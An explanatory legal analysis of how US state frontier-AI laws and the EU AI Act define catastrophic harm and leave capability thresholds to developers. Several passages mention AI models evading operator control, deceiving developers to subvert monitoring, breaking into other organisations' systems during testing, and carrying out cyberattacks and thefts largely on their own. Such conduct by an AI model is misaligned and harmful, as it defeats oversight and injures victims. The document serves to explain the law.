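# Statutory definitions of catastrophic harm and the AI capability thresholds developers choose

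## How the laws combine a fixed harm definition with thresholds chosen by developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on the severe risks of the most capable artificial intelligence models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, and models that evade their operators' control. The three American laws define catastrophic harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. None of them specifies how capable a model must be before it could cause that much harm. Each large developer decides that for its own models, publishes its decision, and must then follow it.

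### Frontier models, capability thresholds and frameworks

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and designed for general use, so that it can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The three American statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

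This compute test determines only which models the law covers. It measures how much calculation went into a model, which is at best a rough guide to its capabilities or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below the threshold. US government testing had indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also put more dangerous models below 10^26 in future.

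A capability threshold, unlike the harm definition, is set by the developer. It is the level of ability at which the developer treats a model as potentially dangerous and takes further steps. For example, a company might decide not to release a model without extra safeguards if the model can guide a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience through producing a known pathogen as a weapon. The ability to give that guidance is the threshold. To test for it, the company might have specialists question the model, or compare how far novices get on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. If the results put the model below the threshold, the company releases it with its ordinary protections. If they put it at or above the threshold, the company adds filters, guards the model's files more tightly or holds back the release. The rule doesn't include a number of deaths, so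 under these laws the developer has to work out how an ability of that kind relates to a harm of a given size.

Companies were writing such thresholds before any statute mentioned them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine companies' policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Unlike most of the others, xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores in their thresholds.

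A large developer sets out its thresholds in its frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. California's legislature adopted this practice from industry. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with establishing frameworks voluntarily but states that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute therefore makes the framework compulsory and lists ten topics it must cover. These include thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company.

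### Which laws are in force

As of 4 December 2026, California's law and the EU's duties are in force. New York and Illinois have enacted their laws, but neither has taken effect.

| Law | Developers under the fullest duties | Dates | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Training above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | In effect since 1 January 2026 | In force |
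| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Training of at least 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU | Duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same tests as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same tests as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in effect |

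According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two tiers. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a large frontier developer, one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, must also write a frontier AI framework. The law therefore does not require a small company to set capability thresholds, even if its model is very capable.

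New York took longer to settle its text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the operative article with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express territorial limit.

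Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same two figures, the same single-incident rule and the same exclusions. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day a large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement on file with the state. The duty to have a framework begins a year later, on 1 January 2028. A yearly independent audit of compliance, which neither of the other states requires, also becomes mandatory then, although a company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date gets 90 days. The delay probably matters little, since the same companies already need a framework for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's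 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard.

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU AI Act's safety requirements bind any frontier company that used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A company can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have. Companies that decline, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later. The EU rules centre on systemic risk, which has no casualty or damage figure.

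No equivalent federal statute exists, though there are proposals for one. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for further safety legislation on 18 November 2026. These recommendations do not yet change anyone's duties.

### What the legislature fixes and what the developer fixes

The legislature defines the harm, and developers cannot change the figures of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in that definition. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

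SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the developer and sets none itself. Its key provision, section 22757.12(a)(2), requires the framework to describe how the company approaches defining and assessing "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Because the statute defines "catastrophic risk", the developer's thresholds are tied to the legislature's definition of harm. The word "could" means that the assessment covers what a model might enable, before any harm has occurred.

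How closely the laws tie a developer's thresholds to the harm definition depends on their wording, which is looser than it first appears. California directly requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. Morrison Foerster treats the two states' frameworks as identical, while Kodama and Chen read New York as demanding more detail. Morrison Foerster is right about the list of topics, but the texts differ on how fully a developer must explain itself, which supports Kodama and Chen's reading. Illinois copied California's wording.

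Much else in the framework depends on the threshold. The next provision covers how the developer applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments" against its thresholds. Another covers how it reviews those assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases the model, the developer must publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework, with their results. If a threshold is badly placed, the developer can follow every later step exactly as written and still miss a dangerous model.

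SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to implement and comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised extra safeguards at a certain capability level, and then released a model above that level without them, would be breaking state law as well as its own policy. But the company can change its framework without the state's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

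Two reports give reasons for dividing the work this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, also favours compulsory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For example, a threshold written into a statute in 2025 might well have referred to tests that every new model now passes.

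Letting developers set their own thresholds creates a conflict of interest, because a developer must spend money and time when its model crosses one. How much this matters depends on whether the legislature's definition of harm restrains the developer's choice at all.

### Two senses in which the definition is an outer bound

People often think of the statutory harm level as the outer limit of these laws, but "outer limit" can mean two things that are easy to confuse.

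The fixed definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 limits what a developer has to assess and plan for in advance. If a model's worst realistic misuse is an attack that kills 20 people, the developer's framework need not address it, unless the same attack could also injure enough others or destroy enough property to meet the definition, which requires more than 50 deaths when deaths are the only harm. SB 53 still covers some smaller harms. For example, a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. Developers also keep any duties they have under other statutes.

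The provision could also be read as limiting the developer's choice of threshold. If a developer set a threshold that a model crosses only when it could help kill 10,000 people, a model that could help kill 500 would stay below it. Yet a foreseeable and material risk of 500 deaths, in an incident of a listed kind, is a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition. Arguably, then, the threshold fails at the job the provision describes, because it does not identify the models that could pose a catastrophic risk. On that reading, no developer may set its threshold higher than the ability needed to cause the statutory harm. It can also be argued that the provision only requires developers to describe the thresholds they actually use, so a frank description of a very high threshold would satisfy it.

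The limit on reach follows directly from the definition, but the limit on the developer is a matter of interpretation, so someone can accept the first without accepting the second.

### Three cases to test

Three kinds of threshold put pressure on the arrangement at different points:

- **A threshold that ignores lesser harms.** The developer sets its thresholds by reference to the statutory harm level and has none for a model that could contribute to a dozen deaths or $100 million in damage.
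- **A threshold far above the statutory level.** The developer acts only when a model could contribute to, say, thousands of deaths, and takes no further steps for models that could contribute to hundreds. It may still expect to build a model that crosses the threshold one day.
- **A threshold that never triggers.** The developer puts the level of ability so high that no model it expects to build would reach it. The framework contains a threshold and a procedure for what happens next, and the company does not expect ever to use the procedure.

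## How large the harm must be under California and New York law

Harm is large enough under both California and New York law if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three listed ways.

Either the casualty figure or the property figure is enough on its own, and the two can't be combined. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. A theft of $1.1 billion that hurt nobody would meet the property figure, although most people would consider the attack worse. The definition doesn't limit where the victims live or how soon after the incident they die.

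### Who counts towards the casualty figure

The casualty threshold in these laws is "more than 50," which means at least 51, though summaries sometimes say that 50 are enough. The difference will rarely matter, because nobody can forecast casualties that precisely.

Legislative staff left serious injuries out of two summaries of California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes catastrophic risks in its synopsis as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A few pages later, it gives the full definition, which includes serious injury. The committee's earlier analysis for a hearing on 16 July, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), has the same error in its synopsis, with 100 deaths instead of 50. Chemical attacks tend to injure far more people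 than they kill, so anyone who relied on either synopsis would think the law much narrower than it is.

Deaths and serious injuries almost certainly count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people. An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 others would meet it, with a total of 55. A developer could argue that the text requires 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries, not a mixture. That reading is strained, and the California act requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

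Neither statute defines "serious injury". The California text, as AGORA reproduces it, uses three terms for harm to a person. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury". A loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes "bodily injury". A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of "serious physical injury". Courts usually assume that a legislature means something different when it changes its words. On that assumption, a serious injury must be worse than a bruise, which is already a bodily injury. It might also include severe psychiatric harm, since the drafters wrote "physical" in the 24-hour rule but left it out of the definition.

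Other California statutes define serious injury in ways that a court might borrow. The Penal Code defines serious bodily injury as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as a concussion or broken bone. Under the Labor Code's rules on workplace accidents, the test depends mainly on whether the victim needed a hospital stay for more than observation or tests. If hospitals admitted hundreds of people with moderate symptoms after an attack, the choice of definition could considerably change how many counted as seriously injured.

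### What counts as property, and why lost share value does not

Both statutes define property as "tangible or intangible property", so the term covers more than buildings and equipment. Software, data, patents and the money in a bank account are all intangible property.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", while the enacted version counts "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen money very probably still qualifies, because the statute's list of crimes includes theft and it would make little sense to exclude what thieves usually take. The committee's September analysis uses the new phrase in its summary of the bill and the old one in its commentary, so its staff either saw no important difference or forgot to update the commentary.

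The statutes are less clear about losses that follow from damage. Suppose a cyberattack wrecks $50 million of equipment at a port, and the closure costs shippers and retailers $1.2 billion in delayed cargo and lost sales. The equipment clearly counts as property damage. Lawyers usually treat losses like those of the shippers and retailers as economic loss instead, although a claimant could argue from the word "intangible" that expected income under a contract is a form of property. Neither statute explains how to value losses, so it isn't clear whether an old computer system counts at its market price or at the much higher cost of replacing it.

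Under section 22757.16 of the California law, a drop in the value of equity does not count as property damage. The September analysis lists this rule among the exceptions to catastrophic risk, but the legislature enacted it separately from that definition. The amended RAISE Act has the same rule in section 1423, while the version New York passed in June 2025 did not.

Because of the exclusion, if an attack destroys $200 million of a listed company's systems and its shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $200 million counts under the statute. Theft of the shares themselves is arguably different, because the owner loses the property and not just some of its value.

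### How 100 people became 50

California and New York both started with a casualty figure of about 100 and ended with one of more than 50, and the wording around the figures also changed.

| Version | People dead or seriously injured | Property | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | No such wording |
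| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value | A single incident |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 | Same as California | A single incident |

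Neither committee analysis explains why California halved the casualty figure. The September analysis lists many amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including dropping independent audits, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The equity exclusion is also on the list, but the lower casualty figure is not. The lower figure widens the bill by bringing more risks within the definition. Perhaps the bill's supporters obtained it in return for some of the other changes, but the committee gives no sign of that.

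The committee did explain in July why the threshold should be high, writing that it would create a regime in which "only the most dire situations are captured". Both analyses also cite the expert working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill. The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that foundation models add to what existing tools such as search engines already allow. That advice helps explain which kinds of harm are on the list, but it gives no basis for choosing 50 over 100, or for choosing a billion dollars, which stayed the same throughout. Dividing the property figure by the casualty figure gives about $10 million per person in the July version and $20 million in the enacted one. If the drafters had been trying to make the two kinds of harm equivalent, they would have had to explain why the rate doubled.

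New York started with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Harm qualified if it caused at least 100 casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The amendment adopted California's definition and figures. Morrison Foerster presents the amendment as an alignment with California and gives no separate reason for the number 50, so New York probably copied that number with the rest of the text.

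The amendment widened New York's definition by lowering the number of casualties required, but narrowed it by requiring that they come from a single incident. An attack that seriously injured 70 people would not have met the original threshold but meets the current one. Under the original text, a regulator could have argued for adding up the casualties from several attacks that one model made possible, such as 120 from six attacks with 20 casualties each. Under the amended text, those six attacks would meet the threshold only if they counted as one incident.

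### When several attacks are one incident

Neither state defines "single incident". The phrase is better read as applying to both casualties and property damage. There is a small doubt, because it comes directly after the property figure and someone could read it as limiting only that. But the list of ways in which the harm must come about depends on the same phrase, so if the phrase didn't apply to casualties, the list wouldn't either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also applied the phrase to casualties, writing that "such harm must arise from a single incident".

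Suppose that a model, acting with no meaningful human oversight, steals $400 million from each of three banks. The $1.2 billion total meets the $1 billion property threshold only if the three thefts count as one incident.

The July version of SB 53 would fairly clearly have counted the losses from three thefts under one plan together, because the thefts are a scheme and probably a course of conduct too. The original RAISE Act had no single-incident wording to prevent adding the losses. The enacted California text and the amended New York text have only the word "incident", so whether the losses count together depends on the facts.

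If the model used one stolen password to enter a payment system that all three banks shared, and moved the money within an hour, nearly everyone would call it one incident. If it robbed one bank in March, another in April and the third in June, exploiting a different weakness each time, the thefts would look like three incidents even if one person had set the model running. The thefts are harder to classify if the model found a flaw in software that all three banks used and robbed them on successive nights.

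The Attorney General could argue that the thefts had one cause and one perpetrator, and that a court should read the act liberally. The developer would reply that the legislature considered the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and deleted them. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature didn't want the result those words would have produced. The September analysis supports the developer, because it lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the concessions to the bill's opponents. For thefts on successive nights, the developer's argument is probably slightly stronger.

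How thefts are spaced matters less when a developer plans ahead, because a framework covers what a model could do. A model that can take $400 million from each of three banks may well be able to take it from all three at once, and if so, the developer should treat the risk as catastrophic. After real thefts, the spacing could determine whether the losses amount to a catastrophe that the developer must report.

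### Three past attacks measured against the figures

The three past attacks below show roughly how much harm the statutory figures require. None involved an AI model, so they are comparable only in the size of the harm.

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Most counts put the death toll at 13 or 14; the last victim died in 2020, after living for 25 years with severe brain damage. Deaths alone would leave the attack far below the statutory figure, but serious injuries also count. A commonly cited tally has 5,510 people seeking treatment, of whom 17 were in a critical condition, 37 were severely ill and 984 were moderately ill. If only the critical and severe cases count as serious injuries, the total is 54, just three more than the minimum. A test based on hospital stays would probably give a larger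 number. *Report on 640 Victims of the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack*, published by Tetsu Okumura and colleagues in 1996, describes the patients who reached a single hospital. Five arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest, and the hospital admitted another 106 with mild to moderate exposure.

The anthrax letters of 2001 do not meet the casualty threshold. Someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators in two batches, about three weeks apart. The US Department of Justice counted 22 infections, five of them fatal, in its 2010 *Amerithrax Investigative Summary*. Even if every infection counted as a serious injury and both batches counted as one incident, the total would be less than half the number required.

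The letters might still qualify through property damage, since the spores contaminated dozens of buildings. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia, in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (2012), estimated the clean-up at about $320 million. The FBI, in one document, put the total damage above $1 billion. The attack reaches the property threshold only if a court accepts the FBI's total and counts costs well beyond cleaning the buildings. A developer whose model could help someone repeat the attack could reasonably argue that the risk was not catastrophic under the statutes. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because a person who can produce weapons-grade anthrax could also spread it in a way that infects many more people.

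NotPetya is the clearest of the three on property. This malicious software spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017 and disabled computers around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. He put the losses at $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for a European subsidiary of FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. None of these companies lost $1 billion, so on these figures the attack qualifies only if the infections count as one incident. They very likely do, since a single release of the software caused all of them. Much of the damage was lost business rather than destroyed data or equipment, but the attack would still meet the $1 billion property threshold if slightly more than a tenth of the total counted as property damage.

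These cases suggest that the casualty figure of 50 is harder to reach than it sounds, since deliberate chemical or biological attacks have seldom seriously injured that many people. The property figure is easier to reach by computer, because one program can damage thousands of organisations at once.

### Who can change the figures

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of model and developer each year. The legislature didn't ask it to review the harm figures, though nothing forbids it from commenting on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not the harm figures.

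Only the legislature can change these figures, and it would have to amend two definitions. The AGORA text defines catastrophic risk once for developers' duties and again, with the same figures, in the Labor Code to protect whistleblowers. If the legislature amended only one, an employee could be protected for disclosing a risk that the company had no duty to assess, or the reverse. The act doesn't adjust the billion-dollar threshold for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, the threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in a decade, so the definition would gradually cover smaller losses without any vote.

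New York has a somewhat broader process. From 1 January 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must report every year, and the amended text from the New York State Senate lets it recommend updates to any part of the article. It could therefore propose a different casualty figure, but the legislature would have to enact it. The office may also make rules to implement the article, and could plausibly use them to clarify "serious injury" or "single incident", but not to change the number in "more than fifty people". California gives no agency comparable rulemaking power over these terms, so their meaning there will depend on which cases the Attorney General brings and how the courts decide them.

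### The objection that small harms add up

A definition based on single incidents leaves out harm that accumulates across many. If a model acting on its own ran 5,000 separate scams and took $300,000 in each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come near the statutory figure. Similarly, if a model gave expert help with ten unrelated chemical attacks that each killed six people, 60 people would die without any one attack being large enough to meet the definition.

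The committee's September analysis lists financial scams with cloned voices among the malicious uses of frontier models. It also discusses bias, labour market disruption and the weakening of democratic institutions, and treats some of these harms as having already happened. Most of them are spread across many people and events, so the definition leaves them out almost entirely. A law that ignores them may direct developers' attention to rare disasters and away from losses that are more likely and, in total, perhaps larger.

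The reply is that developers would struggle to carry out a broader duty. A company can test whether its model can plan a large cyberattack, but before release it has no good way to test how much small-scale fraud the model will add, because that depends on how many people use it, how well banks defend themselves and what criminals would have done with other tools. A duty to assess all of that could produce long documents full of guesses. In its findings, the legislature called for "targeted interventions", and other laws on fraud, injury and consumer protection still apply to the harms that SB 53 leaves out. Industry groups that opposed the bill already complained that its terms were vague. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they asked for a "brightline threshold" for what whistleblowers could report.

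This is a good argument for some limit, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be a single incident. The July wording would have combined the losses from one scheme or course of conduct. It would have covered the three bank thefts, and probably the 5,000 scams if one operation ran them, without making a developer answer for every unrelated fraud committed with its model. A company that can assess whether its model could carry out one large attack can also assess whether it could carry out a connected series of smaller ones. The deleted phrase would have made the duty somewhat harder to apply in borderline cases because people can disagree about what belongs to a scheme, but they can disagree just as easily about what belongs to an incident.

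## How the harm must come about

A disaster can kill thousands of people and still fall outside California's and New York's definition of catastrophic risk. The model must also have played a part in it in one of three ways, which SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, lists as things the model does:

- The weapons route: the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
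- The autonomous crime route: with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The evasion route: the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

The harm must come about by one of these routes as well as meet the casualty or property figure. A summary that reads "more than 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage, or help with a biological weapon" is wrong because it would include help with a weapon that could only make a handful of people ill.

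Official summaries tend to omit how the harm must come about. The September 2025 synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaves this out, along with serious injuries. The same committee and the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity issued a background paper for a joint hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes reportable incidents as those "resulting in death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages".

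That omission makes the law look wider than it is. If hospitals use a model to check prescriptions and a faulty update makes it approve lethal doses for 80 patients, the deaths meet the casualty figure, but none of the law's routes covers them. A person who made the same careless mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list of crimes. If a model helps someone design an ordinary bomb that kills 200 people, the weapons route doesn't apply, because conventional explosives aren't on the list of weapons.

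### Attacks that a person directs

The autonomous crime route is the hardest to apply, because the words about human oversight limit cyberattacks as well as the other crimes. Suppose a criminal directs a model through an attack that destroys $2 billion of data and equipment. He picks the target, reads the model's reports and approves each stage. The damage is twice the statutory figure, but a human supervised the attack throughout, so on the ordinary meaning of the words this route doesn't apply. The evasion route is almost as hard to apply. If the criminal used a jailbreak, the Attorney General could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, and evading the control of either the developer or the user is enough. But the user got round the developer's control, and the model then followed his instructions.

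A criminal's supervision of a model could count as "meaningful". The purpose of human oversight is to stop a model from doing harm, but the statute also mentions "intervention" and "supervision", and neither word implies good intentions. The legislature's findings provide a better argument for covering criminal attacks. They name malicious use as a source of catastrophic risk and include AI-enabled hacking among the examples. Malicious use involves a human, so if any human involvement excluded an attack, the definition would miss most of the hacking that criminals do with these models. The amount of involvement therefore has to matter. A person who types one sentence and comes back the next day to find a payment system wrecked has started an attack but hasn't overseen it.

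Some real attacks fall between these two cases. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the 10 August 2026 joint hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model against 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work. If that campaign had caused $2 billion in damage, whether it met the definition would have depended on what the people did in the remaining 10 to 20%. Approving each break-in looks like oversight, but setting up and paying for the account does not.

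A developer writing its framework can't rely much on this gap. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the same hearing that a capable system can automate an attack from end to end once it has an objective. If a model needs so little human help, a developer that foresees a supervised attack should probably foresee an unsupervised one too.

### A model that persuades people to harm themselves

If a chatbot persuades 60 people, in separate conversations over a year, to injure themselves seriously, that is probably not a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. It is doubtful whether the conversations count as one incident. Even if they do, encouraging suicide is a separate felony in California and isn't on SB 53's list of crimes. The developer may have trained the model never to encourage self-harm, but a model that doesn't behave as intended hasn't necessarily evaded anyone's control.

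The answer changes if the model tells 60 people at a festival that a poison is a harmless medicine, and they take it and die. Nobody supervised the model, the deaths come from one incident, and a person who did the same thing knowingly would be guilty of murder. But murder and theft both depend on a person's state of mind, and the statute doesn't specify what state of mind a court should assume when it imagines a human in the model's place.

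### Foreseeable and material risks

The definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", and SB 53 doesn't define either adjective. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. If courts apply this test to SB 53, a developer can't make a risk unforeseeable by choosing not to look for it.

What a reasonable developer would anticipate also changes as evidence comes in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing, so no developer can now plausibly call such a break-in unforeseeable. But the risk of a break-in is catastrophic only if the developer can also foresee harm above the statutory figures.

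"Material" probably concerns likelihood, since the definition already sets how large the harm must be. If so, the chance must be more than trivial, although the statute gives no percentage. The size of the harm may still have some influence. A developer would find it much harder to justify dismissing a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing six million people as immaterial than the same chance of killing 60.

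The risk has to be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Because the list includes storage, a developer has to consider what thieves might do with a model's files, even if it never releases the model.

The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it needn't be the only cause. If a group with trained chemists uses a model to tidy up its notes and then releases a nerve agent, the model made no real difference. If the group had failed for months to produce the agent and the model solved the problem, it contributed materially. The case is harder if the group would have succeeded alone in two years but succeeds in two months with the model's help. The developer would have a weak argument that the attack would have happened anyway, because the police would have had another 22 months to find the group and the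 definition doesn't require the harm to be impossible without the model.

The developer is the first to decide which risks are foreseeable and material when it assesses its models, and whether it has to file a report after something goes wrong. Others can disagree with those decisions. If employees who work on these risks have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, SB 53 protects them when they disclose it. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, and the Attorney General can sue the developer.

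The rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Reasonable people can differ widely over whether a small risk is material, so in practice the developer's initial judgement will often stand.

### What the exclusions remove

A risk that meets all of these conditions still isn't a catastrophic risk if any of three exclusions applies. The Assembly committee lists the exclusions for public information and federal activity among the amendments made in September 2025 in response to the bill's opponents.

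A developer can disregard the risk from information its model outputs if the information is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source that isn't a foundation model. This exclusion applies, for example, if a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook. It appears to put the working group's advice about marginal risk into law.

Suppose a model takes facts from 40 published papers, puts them in order, supplies the steps the papers leave out and produces a usable protocol for a weapon. The developer's argument that the facts were already public would be weak, because the exclusion concerns what the model outputs, and nobody could have found this protocol in a library. If scattered facts were enough, the words "substantially similar form" would have very little purpose. The argument would be stronger if the model had only listed the 40 papers, since a search engine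 can do nearly the same, and weaker still if the model had explained why the user's own last attempt failed, because no public source contains that.

Under the exclusion, the protocol also doesn't count as public information just because a rival's model gives it out, even if anyone can download that model for free. It is less clear whether the information counts as public once somebody posts a model's answer on a website, since a website isn't a foundation model. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out an attack itself, however well known the techniques are.

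The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government would cover a military cyber operation that used a frontier model. It doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, or anything a state police force or a foreign army does. It also doesn't cover every risk from a model the government uses. If thieves copied the model from an agency's computers, the danger would come from the theft, not from the government's lawful activity.

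Work by contractors is harder to classify. At the August hearing, a witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described research that measures how much an AI system could help an attacker in cyber operations. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, but a private company runs it. The statute doesn't settle whether that company's work is an activity of the federal government.

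The exclusion for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" applies only if the model didn't materially contribute. The definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion adds little beyond confirming that a model's mere presence in a harmful system isn't enough. Guru told the hearing that attackers now break an attack into small steps, hand the simpler ones to less capable models and return to a frontier model to finish. A frontier model that did only two of ten steps may still have contributed materially, because the weaker models may have been unable to do those two.

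### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" for harm that might happen and "critical safety incident" for events that have already happened. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, whatever thresholds its framework contains. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by the legal site Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically. The definition has four categories.

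| Event | Must harm have occurred? | Depends on the definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Yes, a death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, probably above the statutory figures | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | Yes, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

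The large figures don't apply to every category. For a loss of control, one bodily injury is enough. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, overstated the threshold at the August hearing when she said a loss of control would have to be reasonably likely to kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage.

The category for a catastrophic risk that materialises is also ambiguous. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could kill hundreds, but the wind changes and the release injures only 12 people. One could say that the risk materialised, since the attack took place, and that the 12 injuries resulted from it. Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring harm above the statutory figures. They are probably right, because under the definition the size of the harm makes a risk catastrophic.

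On that reading, a developer has to report a near miss in which nobody is hurt only if the model deceived it.

### The Hugging Face breach

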